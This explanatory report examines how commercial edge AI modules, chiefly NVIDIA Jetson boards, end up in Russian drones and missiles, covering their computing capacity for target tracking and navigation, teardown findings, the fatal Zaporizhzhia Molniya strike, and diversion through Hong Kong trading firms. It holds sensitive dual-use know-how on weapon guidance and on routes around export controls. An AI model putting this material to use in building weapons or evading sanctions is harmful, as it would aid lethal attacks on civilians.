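# Commercial edge AI modules in weapons: how they get there and whether they can be controlled

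## What is an edge AI module, and why would a weapon need one?

An edge AI module is a small computer board that runs trained neural networks inside a robot, a camera or a drone, without a link to a data center. "Edge" is the industry's word for the outer rim of a network, where the sensors and motors are. The best-known family is Jetson, from the US chip company NVIDIA. NVIDIA and its competitors aim these products at factories, shops and delivery robots, and do not sell them to Russia, but investigators have repeatedly found them in Russian drones and missiles. This report covers how the boards get into weapons and whether anything built into a board could stop it from working there. Both answers depend on what the hardware is and how little of it a weapon uses.

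### The hardware

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a long list of numbers, called weights, instead of rules written by a programmer. To train the network, a computer runs it on many labeled examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights, repeating the process until the results are good. For large models, this takes a data center. Running a trained network takes much less computation. It processes a new image without changing its weights and produces an answer such as "truck, upper left, 87% confidence". Edge AI modules run networks that were usually trained elsewhere on bigger machines.

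*Rockchip RKNN Export*, a guide from Ultralytics, the company behind the widely used YOLO family of object detectors, shows that a model can be trained on one machine and run on another. The user converts a finished model on an ordinary PC and copies the result onto the board. For the smallest current YOLO detector, the compressed file takes 4.3 megabytes, about as much as a phone photograph. A weapons maker therefore has to train a model only once, or adapt one that somebody else has published, and can then copy it onto as many boards as it can get. Ukraine adapted publicly available models by training them further on classified battlefield data, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025).

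The Jetson Orin Nano is the entry-level module of NVIDIA's Orin generation. NVIDIA lists a six-core Arm processor for general work, a graphics processor (GPU) with 1,024 cores for the arithmetic of neural networks, and 8 gigabytes of memory. The module draws between 7 and 25 watts, depending on the power mode the user sets. The motors of a small quadcopter draw hundreds of watts, so the module adds little to the load on the battery.

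The module works only when plugged into a carrier board, a second circuit board that supplies power and connections for cameras and other equipment. NVIDIA sells developer kits, which are modules already attached to a reference carrier board, and bare modules for companies that put their own or another firm's carrier board into a finished product. NVIDIA's *Jetson FAQ* tells customers not to use the kits in production. The kits have no specified operating life, while the modules have one of five or ten years. A drone that flies once has little need for a five-year operating life, so a weapons maker has less reason to follow this advice than a maker of factory cameras. The bare modules ship without software, and buyers load their own.

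The Orin Nano kit costs $399 on NVIDIA's listing for the *Jetson Orin Nano Super Developer Kit*, its current name, though many accounts still give the old price of $249. According to JetsonHacks' *August 2026 Newsletter*, the kit came out in 2023 at $499, and NVIDIA cut the price to $249 in December 2024 before raising it to $399. NVIDIA raised prices across the entire Jetson line. Notebookcheck's *Nvidia quietly increases Jetson prices by up to 101%*, from July 2026, puts the bare 8-gigabyte module at $399 in lots of a thousand, up from $299, and the much older Jetson Nano module at $199, up from $99. NVIDIA gave no reason, but industry observers suspect the cost of memory chips. A successor, the Orin Nano 2, is due in the first half of 2027.

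Nearly all of the advertised uses are ordinary. An NVIDIA product page lists shop checkouts, inventory, city traffic, factory inspection and healthcare, and NVIDIA pitched the $249 kit to hobbyists and students as well as commercial developers. In announcing the Orin Nano 2, NVIDIA (2026) also named delivery and inspection drones among the things customers would build with it. An inspection drone and an attack drone both have to work out where they are and recognize what is in front of them, using a small battery and possibly a poor radio link.

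### What the module does in a weapon

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by radio while watching the picture from the drone's camera. Jamming disrupts the radio link with noise, and it tends to do so close to the target, where the defenders keep their jammers and the drone is flying low. Makers can respond by spooling out a fiber-optic cable behind the drone or by automating some of the pilot's work on board. War Room (2025), the online journal of the US Army War College, describes the cable as the earlier step in this contest and AI-based targeting as the next. At *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, an event at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a speaker explained that makers attach a unit, sometimes just a camera and a chip, that gives the drone autonomous navigation and guidance over the "last mile".

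That last-mile function is terminal guidance, the steering of a weapon during the last part of its flight. The pilot flies the drone toward a target, such as a truck, and marks it on the screen. The software stores what the marked patch looks like. In each new image it finds the patch again, measures how far it is from the center, and turns that distance into a steering command. It keeps doing this if the radio link fails. Tracking a marked patch is an old technique, and simpler methods than neural networks can do it, but networks help when the target turns, shrinks or passes behind a tree. Trench Art, a site that covers the war, dates the large-scale use of AI targeting on Ukrainian FPV drones to 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones to 2026.

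The gain can be large. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS scholar and former adviser to the Ukrainian government, estimated in Breaking Defense that such systems often need one or two drones per target where eight or nine were needed before. Suppose, conservatively, that two drones with a $399 module each replace eight without one. The modules cost $798 and save six drones, so they pay for themselves if a drone costs more than $133, as any armed FPV drone does. This calculation leaves out the carrier board and integration, and it relies on one expert's "often", but it has a large margin for error.

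A person still chooses the target here, but once the link is gone, nobody can call off the drone if the truck turns out to be an ambulance.

A module can also help a drone navigate. Long-range drones normally find their way by satellite signals, which an opponent can jam or fake. A drone with a camera and a module can instead compare the ground below with stored satellite images of its route. The software picks out features in the camera's view, such as roads, rivers and the shape of the land, and estimates the drone's position by finding the same arrangement in the stored images. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) describes such a system, citing a government ministry. People set the destination before launch and the software only estimates a position, so this function does not by itself select anything to attack, but it does let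 a weapon travel a long way with nobody watching.

Human control can shrink the most in recognizing and choosing targets. In the Ukrainian long-range system that Euromaidan Press describes, onboard software analyzes live video to identify military equipment, and the drone switches from manual to autonomous control for the final approach. An object detector takes an image and returns a set of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. The software can show the boxes to a pilot, who picks one, or it can pick one itself and wait for a person to approve it. It can also attack the first box labeled "tank" inside an area someone drew on a map before launch, in which case a person has chosen a category and a place, but not a particular vehicle. All three designs can use the same detector on the same board. They differ by a few lines of code, so an inspector with only the bare hardware could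 not tell which one it had run.

Most accounts place current practice well short of full autonomy. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* finds that Ukrainian systems may do individual tasks without direct human control but typically do not find, select and engage targets on their own. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard uses "task-level autonomy" to mean tracking, assisted navigation, terminal guidance and visual lock. On the Russian side, Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* cites the developers of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that went into serial production in May 2025, as saying that it strikes autonomously once an operator has determined the target. Developers have reasons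 to overstate what their product can do, but even this claim leaves the choice of target with a person. However, CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes Russia as moving incrementally toward autonomous decisions, particularly at the front.

### How much computing it takes

Makers rate their chips in TOPS, trillions of operations per second, where an operation is a single multiplication or addition. The models have a matching figure, the number of operations for one image. Ultralytics' *YOLOv8 vs YOLO11* gives 8.7 billion for YOLOv8n, the smallest version of a popular detector from 2023, on an image 640 pixels square. A camera that delivers 30 images a second therefore asks for

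8.7 billion × 30 = 261 billion operations a second,

or roughly 0.3 TOPS. Newer small detectors need less. YOLO26n takes 5.5 billion operations per image by the figures in Ultralytics' *YOLO26 vs YOLO11*, which comes to under 0.2 TOPS, and it is also more accurate.

NVIDIA rates the Orin Nano kit at 67 TOPS. The RK3588, a cheap system-on-chip from the Chinese company Rockchip, is rated at 6 TOPS, according to the datasheet figure in CNX Software's *Rockchip RK3588 datasheet available, SBC's coming soon* (2021). A system-on-chip is a processor that combines most of a computer's functions on one piece of silicon. At these ratings, running YOLOv8n at 30 images a second would in theory use 0.4% of the NVIDIA board's capacity and about 4% of the Rockchip's.

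Real speed is far lower than these percentages suggest. Ultralytics has timed its own models on both the NVIDIA board (*Quick Start Guide*) and the Rockchip (export guide). The table compares those times, all for models that use 8-bit numbers, with the ratings.

| | Jetson Orin Nano Super | Rockchip RK3588 |
|---|---|---|
| Rated peak | 67 TOPS | 6 TOPS |
| Smallest detector (YOLO26n), time per image | 3.8 ms | 41.2 ms |
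| Images a second at that speed | 263 | 24 |
| Largest detector (YOLO26x), time per image | 20.0 ms | 287.4 ms |
| Images a second at that speed | 50 | 3.5 |

The Orin Nano processes an image in 3.8 milliseconds. That is about 1.4 trillion useful operations a second, or about 2% of its rating. The Rockchip also reaches about 2% of its rating.

The rating itself explains part of the gap. The 67 TOPS are "sparse" TOPS, which apply only to networks where a fixed share of the weights are zero and the chip can skip them. NVIDIA gives 33 TOPS for an ordinary, "dense" network. The 67 TOPS rating also applies only in the 25-watt mode. The board was rated at 40 sparse TOPS until a software update in December 2024 let it run at higher clock speeds, and a designer who wants to save power loses some of that gain.

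Memory also limits speed. The Orin Nano's arithmetic units have a dense peak of 33 trillion operations a second, but its memory delivers at most 102 gigabytes a second. The chip would have to do more than 300 operations on every byte it fetches to keep those units busy. Many layers of a small network do fewer, so the units sit idle part of the time. Software matters too. On the same Orin Nano, unoptimized YOLO26n takes 15.6 milliseconds, four times as long as the 8-bit version that NVIDIA's tools produce, though the 8-bit version loses a little accuracy.

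Both sets of timings also leave out the work before and after the network runs, such as resizing the image and sorting out overlapping boxes. In *Low Performance*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a team detecting red and blue robots had expected each image to take 4.9 milliseconds. In one sample, preparation took 3.8 milliseconds, the network took 13.5 and the remaining processing took 8.0. The whole system processed 20 images a second, while Ultralytics' timings for the board imply more than 200.

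The Rockchip's 24 images a second would fall just short of the target of 30, but that number is probably too low. Ultralytics measured it with an older version of its conversion software and plans to replace the figure. Seeed Studio's *RK3576 and RK3588 Computer Vision Benchmarks* gives 73.5 images a second for YOLOv8n, the more demanding model, on a single core of the chip's neural processor. Because results for the same chip can differ threefold, any single benchmark is weak evidence of its speed. By either measurement, a chip with less than a tenth of the Orin Nano's rating can run a small detector at close to camera speed or well above it.

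Only the faster board, the Orin Nano, runs the largest YOLO26 model fast enough to steer by. That model scores 57.5 on the standard accuracy test, against 40.9 for the smallest. The extra speed also allows higher-resolution images, which help because a vehicle a kilometer away may cover just a few pixels. Doubling the width and height of the image quadruples the arithmetic, which takes YOLOv8n at 30 images a second from about 0.3 trillion to about 1 trillion operations a second. A faster board could also let a long-range drone navigate and search for targets at once. A weapons maker with free choice would take these advantages, but they are mostly unnecessary for following one truck over the last few hundred meters.

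### Dual-use goods, sanctions and diversion

Products like these are dual-use goods, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. Dual-use goods range from machine tools to chemicals, and governments treat some much more strictly than others.

Sanctions and export controls can both restrict the sale of these modules. Sanctions are penalties that a government puts on a country, company or person, often by banning business with them. Export controls apply to products and set out which goods may leave a country, for which buyers and for what purposes. To export a controlled item, the seller may need an export license, which is a government's permission to send it to a given country or buyer.

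Diversion occurs when a lawfully sold product goes to a buyer or use that the law or the terms of sale forbid. It often involves transshipment, which means sending goods through a third country. This can hide their destination, but much lawful freight also moves this way. In 2023 the NVIDIA FAQ listed mainland China, Hong Kong and Turkey, but not Russia, among the places where the company offered its Orin Nano modules. A distributor in Hong Kong could sell fifty modules to a local robotics firm, which could resell them to a trader who ships them to a drone factory in Russia. The distributor's sale would be lawful, and the distributor may have no way of knowing about the later transactions. The modules arrive blank, and the factory would load its own software onto them, just as a maker of checkout cameras would.

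## What have investigators found in recovered weapons?

Investigators cannot tell from a bare module which targeting program it ran, and in Ukraine they often start with less than that, such as a scorched board from a field. News reports tend to conflate three claims based on these remains, each stronger than the last: that the module was in the weapon, that it guided the weapon, and that it chose the target without a person. A clear photograph can establish that the module was in the weapon. To show that it guided the weapon, investigators need evidence about its connections or the contents of its memory. To show that no person chose the target, they also need to know what the operators set before launch and whether the operators could intervene afterwards.

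### How a teardown works

Investigators take recovered weapons apart to identify the components and their makers, a process called a teardown. A weapon that works as intended destroys much of the evidence, so the best specimens are those that failed to explode or that air defenses brought down. Investigators therefore see too few of the weapons that worked. Ukrainian forces shot down one specimen, the MS001 variant of the long-range Shahed drone, near Sumy in June 2025, according to UNN's *The HUR showed the innards of the modernized Shahed-136 with a camera* (2025). Russian designers have also tried to prevent teardowns. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) describes an intercepted Molniya, a small fixed-wing attack drone, with a second detonation circuit that fires when somebody opens the top cover.

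Investigators then read the markings on the parts. The processor from the S-71M, a new air-launched cruise missile, carries the code TE980M-A1, which HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* matches to the 16-gigabyte Jetson Orin NX, a faster relative of the Orin Nano. But markings can be hidden or false. In some pictures of the Lancet attack drone, tape covers the logo of the Czech company that made the motor, as Faragasso notes in *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*. Ukrainian military intelligence found that most parts of the V2U, another attack drone, were Chinese despite their Russian labels, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*. The Open Source Munitions Portal (2025), an online archive of munition photographs, shows a radio from a Gerbera drone labelled as an industrial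 modem for fixed sites. Ukrainian military analysts identified it as a different and much more capable module, which links many radios into one network.

Dates matter because Russia could have bought parts lawfully before the war. NVIDIA stopped selling directly to Russia in March 2022, according to Jackson's *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (2026). OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile* notes that the Orin NX came out a year after the company closed its Russian offices. The one in the missile therefore cannot be prewar stock.

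Chips also carry production codes, commonly four digits for the year and week. Dovhaniuk's *A microcomputer was discovered in the new Russian Monochrome missile* gives the S-71M module's manufacturing date as March 2025, while HotHardware gives October 2025. The code 2510 would explain both, because the tenth week of 2025 fell in early March and a reader who took the 10 for a month would get October. This is a guess, since neither account prints the code. On either date, the chip was made at least three years after NVIDIA stopped selling directly to Russia.

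Investigators can send a serial number to the maker and ask who bought the part. The maker can look up its own first customer, often a distributor, but other companies hold the records of any later sales. After the motor was found in the Lancet, the Czech company said its sales to Russia had ended in 2022 and the motor had probably come from a third party. NVIDIA says it cannot track its products after sale.

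Outsiders often lack the details needed to request a trace themselves. The public record for the MS001's computer, War & Sanctions' *Computer module NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano Developer Kit* (2025), consists of a product name, the manufacturer and its home country, a photograph and a publication date. The text includes no serial number or date of manufacture. War & Sanctions invites readers who know about the part's origin or supply chain to write in.

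### Who examines the wreckage

Most of the evidence on NVIDIA modules comes from Ukraine's military intelligence agency, the Defence Intelligence of Ukraine (GUR or HUR). It runs War & Sanctions, a public portal with photographs, 3D models and parts lists. The agency has the best access to wreckage, but it belongs to one side in the war and openly wants tighter sanctions, which gives it a reason to draw attention to Western parts. When it announced the S-71M find, it said the discovery showed the need to tighten sanctions pressure, according to ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile*. Even so, the agency's statements are often more careful than the headlines about them.

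Conflict Armament Research, a British organization, sends its own staff to document weapons and then asks manufacturers to trace the parts. The European Union and several governments have funded its work, and it relies on manufacturers to keep answering its requests. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defense think tank with funding from governments and arms companies, has studied foreign parts in Russian weapons that Ukraine captured.

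The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group best known for its work on nuclear proliferation, campaigns for stricter controls. Faragasso's report on the Lancet, which the institute published, recommends that manufacturers stop selling critical parts through distributors and stop exporting some of them to China.

These four bodies are less independent of one another than they look. Faragasso worked from images on the internet, some of which Defence Intelligence had published, and anyone who wants to handle captured Russian weapons needs Ukrainian permission. The best outside check on an NVIDIA find came from New York Times reporters, who photographed the computers inside two Molniya drones and sent the pictures to NVIDIA. The company confirmed that the pictures showed a Jetson Orin (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely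 by AI*). NVIDIA had nothing to gain from its product being found in a Russian weapon, so its confirmation is credible.

### The finds

The table lists the main finds in the order in which they became public. Ukrainian investigators made all of them.

| Weapon | NVIDIA module | Made public | Source | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet | Jetson TX2 | March 2023 | Faragasso | Present; may track targets; an operator controls the drone |
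| V2U | Jetson Orin on a Leetop board | June 2025 | Defence Blog | Present; Ukraine says that it selects targets |
| Shahed MS001 | Jetson Orin Nano Developer Kit | June 2025 | War & Sanctions, UNN | Present; probably helps with guidance; a radio link is also aboard |
| S-71M missile | Jetson Orin NX | August 12, 2026 | ArmyInform, HotHardware | Present; function unknown |
| Molniya | Jetson Orin | August 24, 2026 | Kramer | Present; probably guides the drone; may choose an object at a site that people picked |

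The Lancet is a loitering munition, a drone that can circle over an area until its operator finds a target. Its Jetson TX2 module is a 2017 model, so it could have reached Russia before the invasion, and its presence alone does not prove diversion after 2022. Faragasso writes that the module can seek and track objects autonomously, but also that it relays information about possible targets to an operator on the ground. Three years later, Defence Intelligence published a fuller parts list for the Lancet and a smaller munition, the Scalpel. dev.ua's *GUR discovered 62 foreign components in the Lancet and Scalpel drones* reports that operators still control both in real time. It also reports that investigators had recorded attempts to add autonomous guidance to the Lancet, and that its Jetson-based modules "can be used" for automatic tracking. That wording describes a capability and does not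 show that a Lancet has ever hit a target its operator did not choose.

Defence Intelligence identified the V2U's computer as a Leetop A203, a Chinese product built around a Jetson Orin module. The agency says image-recognition software on the drone identifies and selects targets, but TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* notes that nobody outside Ukraine's government has confirmed that the V2U works this way. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronic-warfare specialist and government adviser quoted by Gwara Media (2026), said Russian forces used V2Us against gas stations in Kharkiv in May 2026.

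The MS001 carried the developer kit, which NVIDIA tells customers not to build into finished products. Its maker may have been testing an early version or buying whatever was available. Defence Intelligence said the module was meant to compare the camera's picture with stored models to re-aim the drone or select a target automatically. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* quotes a much stronger claim from a Ukrainian general, Vladyslav Klochkov, who called the MS001 a platform that "sees, analyzes, decides, and strikes without external commands" in a LinkedIn post.

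The rest of the drone's equipment fits that description poorly. UNN lists a radio modem and a system for sending video, telemetry or group commands, which would be less useful to a drone that never needed outside instructions. UAS Vision's *Russia’s New AI Shahed‑136 Drone Uses NVIDIA Jetson Orin AI Processor* reports a more modest view among analysts, who compare the vision system to a missile's seeker and say it provides terminal guidance. *NVIDIA Module Found in Geran-2* (2025), from the Russian website www1.ru, presents the find as a selling point. It uses the Russian name for the Shahed and says the drone can recognize targets in flight at distances of up to 150 kilometers, or fly under an operator's control like an FPV drone. The site may have been embellishing Ukraine's announcement, so it is weak as independent confirmation. The module probably helped guide the MS001, but the evidence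 does not show whether a person approved the target.

Defence Intelligence was most cautious about the S-71M. It said only that the module "may indicate" the use of AI in the missile and gave no details of the module's function, according to a Kyiv Post report in Slashdot's *Ukraine Finds Nvidia AI Chip In New Russian Missile*. Military analysts cited by HotHardware say the module probably processes images from a Chinese Honpho camera and adjusts the missile's course until impact.

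That camera may not be in the missile. Levytska, in *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile*, places it in a jet-powered Shahed. Levytska reports that Defence Intelligence published 35 components from several Russian weapons at once, and the Kyiv Post's wording is consistent with this. ArmyInform and Dovhaniuk attribute the camera and the other parts to the S-71M, although their own lists describe some of the parts as components of the Kinzhal, a different missile. If Levytska is right, the main published reason to think that the module guides the S-71M by camera no longer holds. The cruise missile would still contain an NVIDIA computer, but nobody has yet said publicly what it does there.

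Some of the weapons also contain processors from other makers. dev.ua lists the US company Xilinx among the suppliers of parts in the Lancet and Scalpel. Xilinx makes programmable chips that can run neural networks but are also widely used for ordinary signal processing, so finding one is weaker evidence of AI than finding a Jetson. Small computers can also be used for tasks that don't involve AI. According to NAKO, a Ukrainian anti-corruption group, Russia has fitted Shaheds with Raspberry Pi boards, cheap computers popular with hobbyists, to send video over mobile networks.

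Drone makers' advertising can show what a part was meant to do, which a burnt circuit board seldom can, although sellers exaggerate. The Russian company Albatross has used a Jetson in the onboard analysis unit of its M5 reconnaissance drone, according to Faragasso, who cites the company's catalog. UAS Vision's *NVIDIA Technology Found in Russian Military Drones*, which summarizes an investigation by the Ukrainian volunteer group InformNapalm, adds that the Albatross website resold Jetsons and offered support for them.

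All the modules in the table come from the war in Ukraine. Russia tested Lancets in Syria before the 2022 invasion, but the teardown that revealed the TX2 took place in Ukraine. Defence Intelligence judged from the MS001's airframe that Iran had built it, and warned that Iran could use Russian improvements in the Middle East. That warning makes finds outside Ukraine plausible, but it is only a forecast. Ukraine also has an agency that takes weapons apart and publishes the results, so the country's prominence in the table partly reflects where people have looked.

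### The Zaporizhzhia strikes

On July 6, 2026, Russian drones attacked a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in southeastern Ukraine. One of them, a Molniya, hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. Kramer reported in August, citing Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team, that an experimental AI system had guided the drone. People had programmed it to fly to the station. Once close, it was to select its exact target, most likely propane tanks, by itself.

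Ukraine says Russia had been testing such drones in the city since May, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the Times report. Investigators had already found wreckage with a camera and a small computer but no antenna for an operator's signals. In July, nobody outside the investigation had publicly confirmed the computer's make, and TechRadar treated the claim that it was a Jetson as speculation. The Times photographs later showed the make of the computer in two unexploded Molniyas.

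The drone that killed three people was a third one, and Meduza points out that its wreckage does not appear in the Times article. Ukrainian officials say it also carried an NVIDIA module, but nobody outside Ukraine has publicly checked this. The two confirmed modules make the claim credible, and it would be odd for Russia to test different computers in otherwise identical drones.

Several findings make a good case that the module steered the drone. The recovered drones had no antenna for an operator, and none of the group of about six that flew on July 6 was transmitting, which rules out a pilot on a radio link. A simple autopilot could still have flown them to preset coordinates without any AI. But they also carried a camera, and on a drone that cannot send pictures, a camera is useful mainly if something on board analyzes them. The most important evidence is the module's memory, which officials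 said was unencrypted and held images of the terrain. A drone needs such images to navigate by camera, but not to follow coordinates alone. However, Ukraine has not published the memory's contents for others to examine.

Officials told the Times that code on the module showed which types of object the drone had been trained to recognize and attack, including propane tanks. The drone had no link to an operator, so nobody could have approved a particular tank during the approach. If the officials have read the code correctly, the drone was built to make that final choice itself, which makes it more autonomous than "last mile" systems, in which a pilot marks the target first.

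People still played a large role, choosing the city, the gas station and the kind of object to hit. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the drone to the Times as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". It never reached its target because, according to The Insider, it failed to get around a building near the gas station. The public evidence does not show whether the software had picked out a tank by then or was still looking for one, and there is no sign that it recognized the three victims as targets. Russia sent an explosive drone built to choose its own aiming point to a civilian gas station in a city, and three civilians died when it crashed on the way in. On this evidence, it would be wrong to say that the drone chose to kill them.

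Kateryna Bondar, the CSIS scholar, told the Times that the strike would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) discusses an earlier report that Ukrainian drones in a "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, with no human oversight. That report surfaced two years after the event and is unconfirmed, but it is a reason to limit any claim of a first to civilian deaths from Russian drones.

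In November the Zaporizhzhia story spread on social media with a picture of the wrong module. The image showed the computer that Defence Intelligence had attributed to a cruise missile, according to El-Balad's *Anne Applebaum* (2026), which summarizes a review by the fact-checking site Snopes. Snopes found no credible evidence that the image or the reporting on the strike was false. It left the claim unrated because it lacked primary evidence, and it sent questions to the Russian Defense Ministry and the Ukrainian Air Force. Jackson takes "primary evidence" to mean confirmation from Russian forces, which is unlikely to come during the war. Independent specialists could learn more from a copy of the module's memory, because they could run the recognition software on test pictures and see what it picks out.

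Investigators may not often be able to read the data on a recovered module. Disk encryption is an ordinary software feature, and a drone maker who used it well would leave them little more than the circuit board to examine.

### How many weapons carry the modules?

Jackson, an American lawyer, counted nine NVIDIA entries among the 6,377 component records on the War & Sanctions portal after its update of November 13, 2026. They cover Zala reconnaissance drones, the Zala T-20, the Lancet, the V2U, the Shahed-136, a drone called the Klyn and the S-71M. They do not include the Molniya, the subject of most of the year's headlines, which Jackson adds, citing the Times.

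Nine records out of 6,377 is 0.14%, which makes the modules look vanishingly rare. That figure is misleading, because a weapon contains dozens of recorded parts and usually needs only one such computer. The portal had 214 entries for weapons, or about 30 component records for each. If every one of them had a single record for an NVIDIA computer, NVIDIA's share of all records would still be only

214 ÷ 6,377 = 3.4%.

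The 214 weapon entries are a better denominator for the nine records. If each record belongs to a different entry, about 4% of the entries include an NVIDIA part.

Neither percentage measures how many of the drones and missiles that Russia launches contain a module, because one record in the portal can stand for a part in a single prototype or in thousands of identical drones. Dovhaniuk reports that the weapons in one night's attack, on July 2, contained 35,000 foreign components, more than five times the number of records in the portal.

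A part recorded in one weapon may not be typical of that weapon type. The Shahed's NVIDIA entry comes from the MS001, one variant of a drone that Russia launches in large numbers. In July 2026, a year after that find, Beskrestnov said in NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026) that full AI automation of the Shahed was only a matter of time. In September, he still described AI target recognition in Shaheds as a future development.

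## How do the modules reach weapons makers?

The module in the S-71M missile left the factory at least three years after NVIDIA stopped selling to Russia, so somebody else must have sold it there. Nobody appears to have published the full path of that module, or of any other that investigators have recovered, but public evidence covers parts of it. Customs records show goods crossing the Russian border, company registers show who owned the firms that sent them, and sanctions notices sometimes name the military buyer. Most of the goods in these records came from trading firms in third countries. Weapons makers can also get modules inside finished computers from other manufacturers, or one at a time from shops and second-hand sellers.

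### Where NVIDIA loses sight of a module

NVIDIA, distributors and online shops all sell Jetson products. A distributor can ask a buyer what it plans to build, but both the distributor and NVIDIA lose track of a module at the first resale outside their sales network. That resale may happen in Shenzhen or Dubai, months before anyone ships the module to Russia.

The first resale is often ordinary business. Some companies sell ready-made computers that combine a module with a carrier board, such as the Leetop A203 found in the V2U attack drone. When NVIDIA or a distributor supplies a company like Leetop, it is selling to an industrial customer with an obvious civilian use for the product. Leetop then sells the computers under its own name to buyers who have no contract with NVIDIA. The A203's presence in the drone does not show that Leetop broke any law, because a reseller or a later owner could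 have supplied the drone's maker.

NVIDIA says it halted sales to Russia in March 2022 and requires its customers to obey US law. In the Reuters investigation *Illicit chip flows to Russia seen slowing* (Pomfret and Martina, 2024), a company spokesperson said NVIDIA cannot track products after sale but will take "appropriate action" against any customer who violates US export controls. Two months earlier, NVIDIA (2024) had described its products as "general purpose platforms intended for socially beneficial purposes" and made a similar promise about customers who break its terms of use.

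Both promises concern NVIDIA's customers, and a trader who ships modules from Hong Kong to Moscow may never have dealt with the company. NVIDIA may first learn of the trader from a journalist. *російські компанії придбали продукцію Nvidia на понад €100 млн попри санкції* (Molotov, 2026) reports that the Finnish public broadcaster Yle asked NVIDIA in 2026 how it controls who finally receives its products, and got no answer. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has called on the company to supervise its sales more closely.

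InformNapalm, a Ukrainian volunteer group, doubts that NVIDIA made a clean break. It cites internal documents and emails from Albatross, the Russian drone maker that used a Jetson in its M5, and alleges that the two companies had cooperated since at least 2016 and continued after the US sanctioned Albatross. The most recent item UAS Vision describes is a February 2024 email inviting Albatross to NVIDIA's annual conference. Companies send such invitations to long mailing lists, so the email suggests carelessness in leaving a sanctioned drone maker on NVIDIA's list, but it is not evidence of a sale.

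### Shops and second-hand sellers

After a shop sells a module, it may not know where the module goes. The computer in the Shahed MS001, which Ukrainian military intelligence (GUR) lists in *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (2025), was a developer kit, the version that hobbyists and students buy. Its buyer could have ordered it from an authorized shop, an unofficial reseller or a previous owner, and published sources don't show which.

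NVIDIA suggests that the modules are bought used. In 2024 its spokesperson told Reuters that "pre-owned Jetsons are available through many second-hand channels", and the company gave almost the same answer about the S-71M in August 2026, according to OODA Loop. This is plausible for the Jetson TX2 in the Lancet, a 2017 model that civilian owners have had years to replace and sell. It is less plausible for the S-71M missile, whose module was either ten or seventeen months old when Ukraine announced the find, according to the two published readings of its markings. In that time a first owner would have had to buy and give up the module, a trader to get it to Russia, and a factory to build it into a missile. This is possible, but a trader reselling unused stock is a simpler explanation. "Pre-owned" may also include modules that a company bought and resold unopened, in which case NVIDIA's statement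 would cover sales by trading firms too.

Unofficial sellers do a lot of legitimate business, partly because the official ones run out. In *Jetson Orin Nano Super Availability*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a customer complained that the three official resellers in the EU had been out of stock for months and that all other sellers were charging four times the normal price. The customer asked NVIDIA to sell kits directly, with a limit of one per person. Another customer had ordered a kit on December 25 and now expected it in late April or May.

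At four times the kit's launch price of $249, each module would cost $996. Suppose again that two drones with modules replace eight without. The two modules would cost $1,992 and save six drones, so they would pay for themselves if a drone cost more than $332. That markup would use up much of the saving on the cheapest FPV drones, but it would hardly matter to the maker of a cruise missile.

Quantity is the bigger difficulty with retail. Testing a prototype takes only a handful of boards, but a factory building thousands of drones needs a steady supply of identical ones, which is hard to get from shops that are out of stock and used boards of different ages. Retail and second-hand purchases can therefore explain a few odd finds more easily than mass production.

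### Trading firms

The best evidence for larger quantities comes from customs records. When goods enter Russia, the importer declares their sender, recipient, type, weight and value. C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates security threats, has collected many of these declarations, and two studies published in July 2024 are based on them.

According to the records Pomfret and Martina used, more than 200 companies registered in Hong Kong sent nearly $2 billion of goods to Russian buyers from August to December 2023, including $17.6 million of NVIDIA products. Traders had earlier bought and sold the NVIDIA products in countries including China, Taiwan, Turkey, Thailand, Serbia and the United Arab Emirates. Some of the consignments contained Jetson TX2 systems, the model found in the Lancet, which shows that the Hong Kong trade included edge AI modules, and not only NVIDIA's other products,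 well after 2022.

Malachor Electronics sent two shipments, worth $1.58 million and $1.21 million, to a Moscow company called Lotos. Together they made up 16% of the total. Malachor listed a company secretary's office in Hong Kong's business district as its address, and Reuters could not reach its director. NVIDIA's spokesperson gave no details about the shipments. Reporters who visited other senders' addresses found shuttered offices. The listed address of one sender, Align Trading, was a moldy room piled with hundreds of letters from the companies registry. Align had sent two cargoes of specialized French chips worth about $1 million each.

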